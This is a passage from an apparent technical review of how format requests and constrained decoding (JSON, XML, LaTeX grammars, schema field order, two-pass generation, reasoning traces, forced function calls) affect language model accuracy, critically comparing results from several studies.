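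They explain the losses by showing that models were less confident in the first token of masked answers than of free ones. But they looked only at questions where the free answer was right and the masked one was wrong. Low confidence is expected in wrong answers, so this comparison can't show that the mask caused the errors.

### GPT-5.4 nano and the XML grammar

The largest loss from masking in Lee and colleagues' data was for GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. It scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in free form and lost only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML, but lost 59.4 points when an XML grammar was also enforced. It lost 28.7 points under a LaTeX grammar and none under a JSON grammar.

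The grammar left room for reasoning, but the model stopped using it. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field held placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the result. GPT-5 nano, the older version, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars. This explanation fits the pattern across formats, though only OpenAI could confirm it. Testing the model only with a JSON grammar would not have revealed the problem.

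### Valid bookings with the wrong duration

Accuracy also fell in Ray's calendar test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, received 200 requests to book a meeting. When the prompt asked for JSON, all 200 outputs matched the schema and 91.5% were correct bookings. When a mask enforced the schema, all 200 still matched it, but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 failures, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, the model wrote 180 minutes for a 30-minute request.

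A calendar program would have accepted every one of these bookings. But masking itself probably didn't cause the drop, because a mask has almost nothing to block if the model already writes valid output almost every time. With 200 valid outputs out of 200, the true rate of invalid output is unlikely to exceed about 1.5%, and a mask for exactly the same schema could change the results by no more than that.

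Something else must have differed between the two runs. The decoding software may have enforced a narrower format than the schema requires, since such software often fixes field order or spacing. The prompts may also have differed. The template that Ray prints doesn't name the required fields, and a small model could hardly have guessed them all 200 times in a row, so the prompt for the unmasked run presumably contained more than this template. Ray doesn't identify the cause. Copying a number from the request also takes little reasoning, so the result is better evidence of a fault in one setup than evidence that constrained decoding generally impairs reasoning.

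Ray's larger experiment gave three small models 1,000 problems each. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that was both correct and usable by software fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, so most of the lost correct answers were ones a program couldn't have read anyway.

Much of that loss probably occurred because the models had no room to write out their working. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, and only a third of the outputs had fitted the schema without masking. In a smaller test with four models, accuracy was 26.8% under the answer-only schema and 36.5% under one that also had a rationale field. Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points under the answer-only schema, while SmolLM2-1.7B gained accuracy because it did so badly when the prompt only asked for JSON.

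Schall and de Melo found the opposite when they added a "thinking" field before the answer. Accuracy fell in all 11 models, and in Phi-3 it dropped from 63.2% to 36.8%. But they had limited outputs on this task to 64 tokens, and if the same limit applied with the added field, truncation could account for many of the failures.

### Translating problems into logic

Masks are most useful when getting the syntax right is a large part of the task. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski, 2025), 13 open models translated problems into formal notation for a separate solver to solve. A translation with a syntax error counted as wrong because the solver couldn't run it.

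With no examples in the prompt, constraining Google's Gemma 2 9B with a grammar raised its accuracy on a set of logic problems from 23% to 51%. Accuracy rose almost entirely because the solver could run more of the model's translations, 90% instead of 41%. Among the translations that ran, about 56% gave the right answer without the grammar and 57% with it.

A grammar helps less when the model can already write the notation. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B produced arithmetic translations that ran 96% of the time without a grammar. Adding a grammar raised this to 99% but cut accuracy from 56% to 36%. In the same test, three other models with at least 9 billion parameters lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 1 point.

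Raspanti and colleagues suspect that the distortion from masking outweighs its benefits in larger models. That could explain losses of a few points, but it is a poor explanation for a 20-point loss in a model that wrote runnable output 96% of the time, unless the grammar also blocked notation that the solver would have accepted.

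## Asking for JSON, XML or another format in the prompt

Most developers who want JSON ask for it in the prompt and list the fields they need. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, asking this way reduced the accuracy of open-weight models more than masking did. Other researchers have found no loss, and one company has reported a gain. Differences in the schemas, token limits and models they used explain much of the disagreement.

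### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* came from a team at the software company Appier and National Taiwan University. The team gave five models three reasoning tasks. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems. Last Letter asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. Shuffled Objects asks who holds what after a series of swaps. The prompts asked for plain text or for JSON, XML or YAML (a data format that relies on indentation), always with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Each figure below is an accuracy averaged over several wordings of the prompt, with plain text first and JSON second:

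| Model | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% → 89.2% | 65.4% → 77.0% | 58.2% → 65.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% → 49.3% | 56.7% → 25.2% | 20.4% → 20.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% → 23.4% | 57.7% → 56.7% | 36.6% → 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 28.0% | 27.0% → 15.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% → 84.2% | 56.8% → 39.0% | 49.4% → 50.5% |

On average, JSON lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, but the fifteen comparisons varied widely. Seven show a loss of more than 10 points, three show almost no change and five show a gain. Small changes in the prompt's wording also had a large effect. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5's accuracy on Last Letter across the prompts was 29 points in JSON and 7 points in plain text.

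One of the paper's examples shows how a format can cause a wrong answer. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. In plain text, GPT-3.5 worked out $400 for the regular hours and 5 × $12 = $60 for the overtime, and answered 460. In JSON, its reasoning field listed the calculations but not their results. The model then had to do all the arithmetic while writing the answer, and it wrote 490.

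Scores on Last Letter were lowest in JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama all scored below 8% in that mode. GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it answered without writing out any reasoning first.

Part of the accuracy loss on GSM8K came from how answers were read from the output. *Let Me Speak Freely?* used a second model to find the final answer in free-text responses. GPT-3.5 scored 75.5% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 43.7% with a fixed search pattern. The main JSON results seem not to have included a similar step to repair broken syntax. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses on GSM8K could not be parsed. In the paper's published version, having a model repair them raised accuracy by 44.8 points, recovering 71% of the loss. For Llama, repair recovered 14.5 of the 25.8 points lost.

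The team concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. That is right for Llama on Last Letter, where accuracy fell by 42 points and only 0.15% of the JSON was unreadable, but it looks wrong for Claude and Llama on GSM8K. Asking for JSON without naming any fields removed nearly all of the GSM8K loss for Claude and GPT-3.5, though Llama still lost about 10 points.

The reply came from .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding and so has an interest in the answer. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt examined the original study's recorded data and found that the JSON-mode prompt for Llama on Last Letter never mentioned JSON or the required fields. It included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool. Kurt also rescored a batch of Llama's plain-text responses to Last Letter. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the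 study's AI reader, and 61% with a slightly longer list of handwritten patterns. The choice of scorer could therefore change the free-form baseline by more than 20 points.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

These results don't quite support Kurt's conclusion that structured generation improves performance. On Last Letter, both runs used the same JSON prompt, and the "unstructured" run only left out the mask, so the comparison tests masking rather than the request for JSON. The task also has only 150 questions, so a gap of 4 points is about six questions. That could easily be chance unless the mask turned almost no correct answers into wrong ones.

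Llama scored 73% with unmasked JSON in Kurt's tests, compared with an average of 28% in the original paper. Kurt's prompt had clear instructions and a worked example in the right format, while the prompts behind the 28% average had no examples. In plain text, Llama scored 66% in Kurt's tests, though with a differently worded prompt. Asking for JSON therefore needn't hurt this model on this task, and the very low JSON-mode scores are weak evidence about JSON's effect.

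However, Kurt's complaint about missing information applies to JSON mode, not to the ordinary JSON prompts, which named the fields and shared a template with the plain-text prompts. The original results therefore still show that a reasonable-looking request for JSON could badly damage the reasoning of some 2024 models. The team's later test suggests that the damage was shrinking. GPT-4o-mini's score on GSM8K fell from 94.6% in plain text to 87.2% when the prompt asked for JSON, but its score on Last Letter rose from 83.1% to 84.7%.

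The same paper found gains on classification. On a set of medical cases with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON raised the accuracy of all five models by 11 to 30 points. The team suggests this is because the format narrows down the possible answers. Some of the difference may also come from free-text answers that the scorer couldn't match to a listed diagnosis.

### Ten models and four formats

In April 2026 Lee and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They asked six open-weight and four commercial models to respond in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX (a language for typesetting documents). The tests were 198 graduate science questions from GPQA, the MATH-500 problems, and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has which attributes. The formats were simple, with a place for the reasoning followed by a place for the answer. Models could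 write up to 8,192 tokens, with their reasoning traces turned off.

Testing six open-weight models on three tests in four formats, each with and without a mask, gives 144 comparisons with free form. Accuracy was significantly lower than in free form in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about 3 or 4 significant results in each direction, so it could explain the gains but not the losses. The comparisons aren't independent, though. Each model answered each question only once in free form, with random sampling. All eight comparisons for a model and test reuse that run, so an unusually good run would make every format look harmful for that model and test.

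The losses were most consistent on MATH-500, where accuracy was significantly worse in 40 of 48 comparisons, compared with 26 on ZebraLogic and 6 on GPQA. But when the prompt alone imposed the format, the average loss was about 3 points on both GPQA and ZebraLogic, compared with 6 on MATH-500. GPQA has fewer significant results partly because it has fewer than half as many questions.

No format was consistently the worst. Again without a mask, the open-weight models lost an average of 5.1 points with JSON, 4.7 with LaTeX, 4.1 with XML and 2.9 with Markdown.

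Explaining the format more fully didn't prevent the loss of accuracy. Prompts contained the formal grammar, two worked examples, or both. Open-weight models lost 3.9 points on average when given both, compared with 4.2 across all three kinds of prompt. Kurt's worked example may have restored Llama 3's accuracy on Last Letter, but these newer models lost accuracy even with examples.

The commercial models did better. The table gives each model's average over the three tests, with the format requested only in the prompt:

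| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when the prompt asks for a format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B (open) | 67.7% | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B (open) | 42.9% | −3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | 56.2% | −4.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 |
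| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 |

Lee and colleagues describe this as a gap between open-weight models and recent closed ones. Another explanation, that stronger models may lose less accuracy, fits the table equally well. The four models that scored above 70% in free form lost little or nothing, while the six below 70% lost 3 to 7 points.

The MATH-500 results are evidence against that explanation. OLMo 3.1 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same free-form accuracy, 91.4% and 91.8%, yet OLMo lost 4.3 points on average and Haiku gained 1.1. OLMo 3 7B started at 90.5% and lost 4.5 points, while GPT-5.4 nano started slightly lower, at 88.9%, and lost only 1.5. Training on structured output seems a likely reason for the difference, because commercial developers have customers who need JSON. Lee and colleagues mention this possibility but can't test it, since the companies don't publish how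 they train their models.

Format requests also affected writing. When prompts asked for LaTeX, a judge model rated Qwen3-8B's writing 13.7 points lower than its free-form writing. The markup itself might have lowered the rating, so the researchers removed it and had the judge rate the remaining prose. The loss was still 10.1 points. For GPT-5 nano, the loss was 4.8 points with the markup and 4.0 without it. Judging by these ratings, most of the loss came from the writing rather than the markup.

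### Shorter outputs and changed answers

Lee and colleagues examined whether output length explained the losses. They paired about 110,000 structured outputs from the open-weight models with free-form answers to the same questions. The structured output was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. They then calculated what they call the flip rate, which is the share of questions a model answered correctly in free form that it got wrong in the structured format.

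The flip rate was lowest when the structured and free-form outputs were about equally long. It rose as the structured output got relatively shorter or longer, passing 40% at the extremes. All six models showed this U-shaped pattern, and masking made little difference to it.

The Eliza problem suggests why the outputs are shorter. A field called "reasoning" seems to call for a summary of the method, and a model that writes one may skip the intermediate results it needs. If so, the format leaves plenty of room for reasoning, but the model doesn't use it. Lee and colleagues also report that models lose much less accuracy when they finish reasoning before they start on the format, which is consistent with this explanation.

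However, the flip rate by itself exaggerates the damage because it leaves out questions that went from wrong to right. It averaged 24.1% without a mask. Since free-form accuracy was 61.5%, roughly 15 of every 100 questions went from right to wrong. But accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11 of every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Comparing two free-form runs would show how much of the 24.1% comes from random sampling.

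Question difficulty could also produce part of the U shape. Hard questions tend to get long free-form answers, which leaves more room for shortening, and models' answers to hard questions are less stable anyway. The curve is therefore good evidence that length and flips are correlated, but weaker evidence that shortening an answer makes it wrong.

Accuracy can also fall when a format makes the output longer. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard maths problems. In free form, the model used a median of 752 tokens and got 60% right. With OpenAI's JSON mode and no particular schema, it used 436 tokens and got 51%, a difference that isn't significant (p = 0.12). With a long schema, it used 852 tokens and got 34%, but much of the extra text went into fields such as an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

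### Formats that improved accuracy

Some models in the study by Lee and colleagues scored higher when they had to use a specific format. The researchers examined these cases and found several unrelated causes.

SmolLM3-3B gained on GPQA because its free-form accuracy was 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a format that made it name a valid option was almost certain to help. OLMo 3.1 32B gained on ZebraLogic because 16% of its free-form responses were bare guesses with no reasoning, which the formats prevented by including a reasoning field to fill in. When the researchers excluded the bare guesses, three of the four apparent gains disappeared.

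On the same puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano scored about 8 points higher in JSON than in free form. In free form, it started with a Markdown table and filled in the cells before working through the clues, and an early mistake then led to others. JSON has no natural place for such a table, so the model went through the clues in order.

The gains of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on ZebraLogic look more like real help with reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points depending on the format, and Grok gained 1 to 12. For each model, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen cases in which only the structured answer was right. Most of the free-form failures were errors of deduction, where the model chose the wrong person or object. The researchers think the template helped these models apply the clues more reliably.

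All these gains depend on what the model does when it writes freely. A format can improve on a poor free-form strategy, but a developer could probably get much of the same benefit by asking the model in plain prose to work through the clues in order. None of these studies tested that on ZebraLogic.

### Larger schemas and harder problems

Fan used a much more demanding schema. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, describe a strategy and name possible pitfalls. It then had to write the solution in steps, each with seven fields, including a description, the inputs, the result and a check. A verification section followed the steps, and the final answer came last.

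On 100 GSM8K problems, this schema changed the accuracy of four models by between −4 and +2 points, none of it significant. Fan then took 100 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 also comes. The long prose prompt in the table is the control that asked for the same content as the JSON without the syntax:

| Model | Short free-form prompt | Long prose prompt | JSON | XML |
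|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Accuracy was about equally poor with JSON and XML, which suggests that the particular punctuation isn't the cause. For GPT-4o-mini, the extra instructions account for about 9 points of the 28-point drop in accuracy, and having to put the content into JSON accounts for the other 19.

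Each problem changes accuracy by a full percentage point, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-4o-mini's free-form accuracy varied between 59% and 62% across Fan's batches. A 28-point loss is far larger than that variation (p = 0.0002).

Fan also tried smaller schemas on the same problems:

| Model | Free form | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Full schema |
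|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With a schema of one reasoning field and one answer field, three of the four models scored slightly higher than in free form, and the fourth scored no more than a point lower. Accuracy then fell as the schema grew for every model except Sonnet, which scored 93.0% under the full schema, a result Fan did not reproduce when repeating the test later. The larger schemas differ in prompt length, number of fields and depth of nesting, and Fan acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

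GPT-4o scored 17.0% in the answer-only column, as one would expect of a model that has to solve competition problems with no written steps. The other models did surprisingly well. They may have written out their working despite the instruction to reply only with the JSON. Fan's scorer would have accepted that, because it could fall back on the last number in the text.

Fan attributes the losses to "capacity competition". On this view, tracking brackets, field order and quotation marks uses some of the same limited capacity as the mathematics, so a format lowers accuracy only when the problem already uses most of that capacity. In support, Fan ran a regression across four harder benchmarks and found that JSON reduced accuracy more for models that scored lower on the other benchmarks (p = 0.004).

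That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regression included only four models. The two strong ones are recent Anthropic models and the two weak ones are older OpenAI models, so capacity is confounded with developer, training and year. Sonnet and Haiku also had nearly identical free-form accuracy on the hard maths problems, but JSON hurt only Haiku. Fan attributes this to Sonnet having more spare capacity, on the evidence that it needs fewer tokens. On 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. But Haiku's longer answers would also reach a token limit sooner, whatever its spare capacity.

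Fan's review of individual errors has the same problem. Of 35 questions that Haiku got right in free form and wrong in JSON, 20 had missing reasoning. Fan attributes this to Haiku breaking off its derivation to fill in other fields. But the token limit cut off about half of Haiku's JSON responses in this experiment, so Haiku probably ran out of tokens before writing many of the missing steps.

GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence for capacity competition, because truncation caused none of its 28-point loss. It also lost 24 points on tracking shuffled objects and 19 on a set of questions about law, physics and philosophy. Something about a large schema clearly interfered with this model's reasoning, but the experiments don't show whether it was the effort of managing the syntax, as Fan proposes, or the order in which the schema made the model work.

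The effect also depends on the type of question. On that last set, Haiku gained 15 points on law and lost 13 on physics, with 100 questions in each subject. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one suits law, whereas physics needs a continuous derivation. With one run per subject, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 to see whether a stronger model would also lose accuracy. Its 5.3-point drop on AIME wasn't significant. On GPQA, Opus got 17 questions right only in free form and 9 right only in JSON, a drop of 4.0 points (p = 0.17). On 500 maths problems from a very hard benchmark, where it scored 28.8%, the corresponding counts were 41 and 40. The AIME and GPQA results suggest a small loss but are far from establishing one. They still make it unsafe to conclude from the results of Lee and colleagues that strong commercial models lose nothing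 on hard problems.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 in two studies

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about 1 point on MATH-500 when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON, and lost 36 points on hard MATH problems when Fan did. Both groups used the same model, named the format in the prompt and drew their problems from the same collection. The experiments differed in three main ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
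| Problems | 500, mixed difficulty | 100, hardest level only |
| Schema | Reasoning and answer | Full schema with nested fields |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Change under JSON | +1.1 | −36.2 |

Difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because Haiku scored higher on Fan's hard problems with the two-field schema (90.3%) than in free form (86.0%) in the same batch. Lee and colleagues found essentially the same result on easier problems. The lower token limit can't explain the gap alone either, because the free-form and two-field runs did well without a higher one.

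The large loss appeared only with both the full schema and the low token limit. Haiku already writes long solutions to hard problems, and the full schema added a lot of text before the final answer. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrank to 4.7 points.

The long prose prompt lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8.0 points without any JSON, so the extra instructions could account for all of the remaining drop. Haiku scored slightly higher in JSON with the higher limit (84.0%) than with the long prose prompt (80.7%), although Fan didn't rerun the prose prompt with the higher limit. These results are not good evidence that JSON syntax itself makes Haiku 4.5 reason worse, so the two studies' findings are much closer than their headline numbers.

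### The 43 null results

Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which seems to contradict most of the above. To infer causality, they tested each format on the same questions with five versions of the instructions, which told GPT-4o to act as the usual expert, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. They then ran paired tests and combined the p-values. They counted an effect as causal if the combined p-value was below the threshold, so "no causal effect" means that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

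The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at significance thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1. At the stricter threshold, two comparisons showed an effect. Accuracy on tracking shuffled objects fell from 99.2% to 96.5% in JSON, and accuracy on Last Letter rose from 94.0% to 97.7% in YAML. Chance would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons, so GPT-4o may not have been sensitive to format on any of these tasks.

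But several of the tasks were unlikely to reveal a loss. GPT-4o scored between 94% and 99% on GSM8K, Last Letter and shuffled objects, which suggests that they were easy for it. It scored close to chance on two others, with 48% on yes-or-no questions about credit decisions and 25% on multiple-choice questions about running computer networks, so a format couldn't have made its reasoning much worse. The network test also had only 40 questions, so even a rise from 25% to 33% in JSON wasn't statistically significant.

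Yuan and colleagues again used the simple schema, with a reasoning field and an answer field, so their result is what the other studies would lead us to expect. Fan found that GPT-4o gained 2 points on GSM8K even with the full schema, and 2 points on hard maths with the two-field schema. GPT-4o lost 12 points only when the problems were hard and the schema was large, a combination Yuan and colleagues didn't test.

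Their results for other models are less reassuring. On shuffled objects, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, the successor to GPT-4o, fell from 98.5% in free form to 85.9% in JSON and 93.4% in YAML. Both drops were highly significant, so a capable commercial model can lose accuracy even with a simple schema. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed no significant change on the three tasks they gave it.

Small open models varied even more. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 84.1% in plain text to 60.3% in JSON on GSM8K, counting only questions for which it produced valid JSON, so invalid output can't explain the drop. In XML it scored 88.2%, about the same as its 87.5% in plain text on the corresponding questions. Most of Phi-3.5-mini's apparent loss in JSON came from invalid output. Its accuracy fell 17 points when the researchers counted invalid responses as wrong, but only 3 when they left those questions out, though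 leaving them out may understate the harm from JSON.

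## Letting the model reason before the format applies

A model usually keeps most of its accuracy if it finishes reasoning before it starts on the required format. The easiest way to do this is to put the reasoning field first. Developers can also apply the format in a second call, or turn on constrained decoding partway through a reply.

### Field order

These two JSON schemas have the same fields in a different order:

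```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"reasoning": {"type": "string"},
                "answer":    {"type": "string"}}}

{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"answer":    {"type": "string"},
                "reasoning": {"type": "string"}}}
```

Let *q* be the question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the answer. A model that fills in the fields in the listed order produces them with these probabilities:

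$$\text{reasoning first: } p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid q, r) \qquad \text{answer first: } p(a \mid q)\,p(r \mid q, a)$$

If the schema puts the answer field before the reasoning field, the model has to choose the answer from the question alone, and the reasoning can only explain that choice. This order uses about as many tokens as putting the reasoning first, but it is little better than a schema with no reasoning field.

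The JSON standard treats the order of fields as meaningless, so software may change it without warning. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, traced a drop in Gemini's accuracy on word problems to the service sorting the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". A question on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes documentation in which OpenAI promises to keep the schema's order and Google describes alphabetical order as the default. Either company may have changed this since, but a developer can check by reading one raw reply. Names such as "explanation" and "final_answer" are safe either way because they are already in alphabetical order.

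*Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* points out that field order should matter less for reasoning models, since they can work out the answer in the trace. But a reasoning field can still help them. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested classification tasks in which only the schema defined the labels. Adding a reasoning field before the label raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 14.6 points with reasoning off and by 17.5 points with reasoning set to medium. If the field helped only by giving the model room to reason, the gain should have been smaller when Sonnet also had a trace. The paper's explanation is that the field gets the model to use definitions it would otherwise treat as layout. The result may therefore have more to do with where developers put instructions than with room to reason.

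### A second call, or a reasoning trace

Two-pass generation keeps the format out of the first prompt altogether:

1. The developer sends the question without mentioning a format, and the model answers in ordinary prose.
2. The developer sends that answer back, to the same model or another one, and asks for it in JSON. A mask can enforce the format in this call.

In *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, an agent first writes its reasoning and intended action as plain text, and a second model, GPT-4.1 mini by default, turns the text into JSON. The second call makes users wait longer and, according to Lee and colleagues, roughly doubles the number of tokens.

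A reasoning trace provides a similar separation between reasoning and formatting in one call. The prompt still includes the JSON instruction, but the model writes its trace first, and any mask applies only to the visible output. The trace uses extra tokens and can be much longer than the answer.

Lee and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary one-pass output across their 72 combinations of open-weight model, test and format. Two-pass generation was significantly better in 42 comparisons and worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on the trace was significantly better in 43 and worse in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

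Averaging their results over models, formats and prompts shows where these gains come from. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the free-form row above them:

| | GPQA | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free form, no trace** | 44.4% | 81.6% | 58.6% |
| One pass with a format | −4 | −7 | −4 |
| Two passes | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| **Free form, with a trace** | 42.3% | 91.3% | 61.7% |
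| One pass with a format | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The 9.2-point gain from the trace overstates its effect on the format tax. On MATH-500, the trace also raised free-form accuracy by about 10 points, so most of the gain there comes from extra reasoning. The better comparison is with free-form answers that also had a trace. Formatted answers were about 1 point less accurate than these on MATH-500 and no less accurate on the other two tests, so the trace removed nearly all of the format tax.

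Two-pass generation also beat free form in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and test, which faithful conversion alone couldn't do. The second prompt repeated the task, so the model had a chance to correct its first answer. A clean answer field may also have helped the scorer find answers it had missed in the prose. Of the average 6.8-point gain, about 5 points brought accuracy back to the free-form level and about 2 went beyond it.

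Truncation may explain most of the trace's 11 significant losses. Eight were on ZebraLogic, and the averages suggest that all eight came from the two OLMo models. OLMo 3 7B's free-form accuracy on those puzzles fell from 69.3% without a trace to 51.7% with one. A long trace could easily have used up the 8,192-token limit before the model gave an answer. Combining a trace with two passes raised accuracy on GPQA and ZebraLogic by about 10 points over free form with a trace, perhaps because the second call had its own 8,192-token limit.

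In tests by Lee and colleagues, models spent very little of the trace discussing the requested format. When the prompt asked for a format, between 0.6% and 3.0% of the sentences in the traces contained words such as "JSON" or "structure", depending on the model. Such words also turn up in ordinary maths and logic, so the share was still 0.6% to 0.8% without a format request. The models could have reasoned differently without mentioning the format, but accuracy barely changed, so a large effect is unlikely.

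Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.72 between trace lengths with and without a format request. This is weaker evidence, because the correlation would be just as high if the request had shortened every trace by a third.

A reasoning trace didn't prevent LaTeX from lowering writing quality. Qwen3-8B's rating was 13.7 points below free form without a trace and 11.9 points below with one, while GPT-5 nano's loss grew from 4.8 points to 7.9. Using two passes without a trace reduced the loss to 6.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for GPT-5 nano. A likely reason is that the model can solve a maths problem in the trace but only plans an essay there, so it still has to write the essay's sentences inside the format unless a first pass has already produced them.

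### Two phases in one reply

Fan tried a cheaper version that needs neither a trace nor a second call. The prompt told the model to solve the problem in natural language in "Phase 1" and to put the solution into JSON in "Phase 2". On the 100 hard MATH problems, the results were:

| Model | Free form | JSON in phase 2 | Full schema from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 82.0% | 54.3% |
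| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 56.7% | 37.4% |

Fan calculates that delaying the format recovered 80% of Haiku's accuracy loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o did better with the delay than in free form, possibly because the two-phase prompt gave it more guidance than the one-line free-form prompt.

But the JSON in phase 2 was also much simpler than the full schema, with only a restatement of the problem, a list of steps with three fields each, and the answer. Fan's schema with an approach, steps and an answer is almost the same, and it did not lower Haiku's accuracy even without a delay. The simpler schema could therefore explain Haiku's whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with Fan's schema, about halfway between its scores with the full schema and with the delay. For that model, delaying the format seems to add roughly 10 points and simplifying the schema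 another 10, although this compares separate batches.

### Forced function calls

Models usually operate other software through function calling. The developer describes a function, and the model replies with the function's name and arguments in JSON. Many services let the developer force every reply to be a function call.

When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers this way, accuracy on the hard MATH problems fell from 60% to 10%. The replies contained only the arguments, with no working before them. Their median length was 328 tokens, compared with 752 for free-form replies.

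Several less strict arrangements on the same problems avoided the loss:

- With the function available but optional, GPT-4o-mini scored 57%, though it called the function on only 8 of the 100 problems.
- GPT-4o, which scored 56% in free form, scored 57% with the function optional. In 70 of its 100 replies it wrote text and called the function as well.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 could write text before its call and scored 88%, compared with 87% in free form.
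- GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when it reasoned in one round and called the function in the next.

The same model could use the function successfully after reasoning, which is good evidence that forcing the call caused the collapse. It is less certain that the drop would be as large with other functions. A 328-token argument contains more than a number, so the result may depend on which arguments the function had and their order. A reasoning model should also lose less accuracy, because it can work through the problem in its trace before the call.

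### Switching the grammar on partway through

Developers who control the decoding software can let the model reason freely and apply a mask only to the answer. CRANE, the algorithm that Banerjee and colleagues built on their theorem about restrictive grammars, does this with a pair of markers:

1. The prompt tells the model, with examples, to write expressions between "<<" and ">>".
2. The model writes without a mask while the software watches for "<<".
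3. Once "<<" appears, the mask blocks every token that would break the grammar.
4. After ">>", the mask comes off until the next "<<".

Models also write marked expressions in the middle of their working, so without the last step, the first marked expression would end the free reasoning.

On the algebraic word problems, nine models averaged 36.7% accuracy with CRANE, 31.6% with written steps and no grammar, and 28.3% with a grammar from the start. CRANE's outputs were only about 6% longer than those with steps and no grammar, so extra computation is a poor explanation for its 5-point gain over them. Fewer syntax errors explain part of the gain. The share of valid expressions rose from 88.9% to 93.7%, but only about a third of valid expressions had been correct without the grammar, so the additional valid ones should add less than 2 points. Banerjee and colleagues also restricted expressions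 to variables defined in the problem, which may account for some of the rest.

The logic-translation test gives cleaner evidence for reasoning first, because the ordinary grammar already allowed reasoning in comments. Three models averaged 39.9% accuracy with CRANE and 35.0% when the grammar applied from the start. About 83% of translations compiled under both methods, and CRANE's outputs were slightly shorter, so neither validity nor length can explain the gain. The gain was modest, but each model got 6 to 14 more of the 203 problems right.

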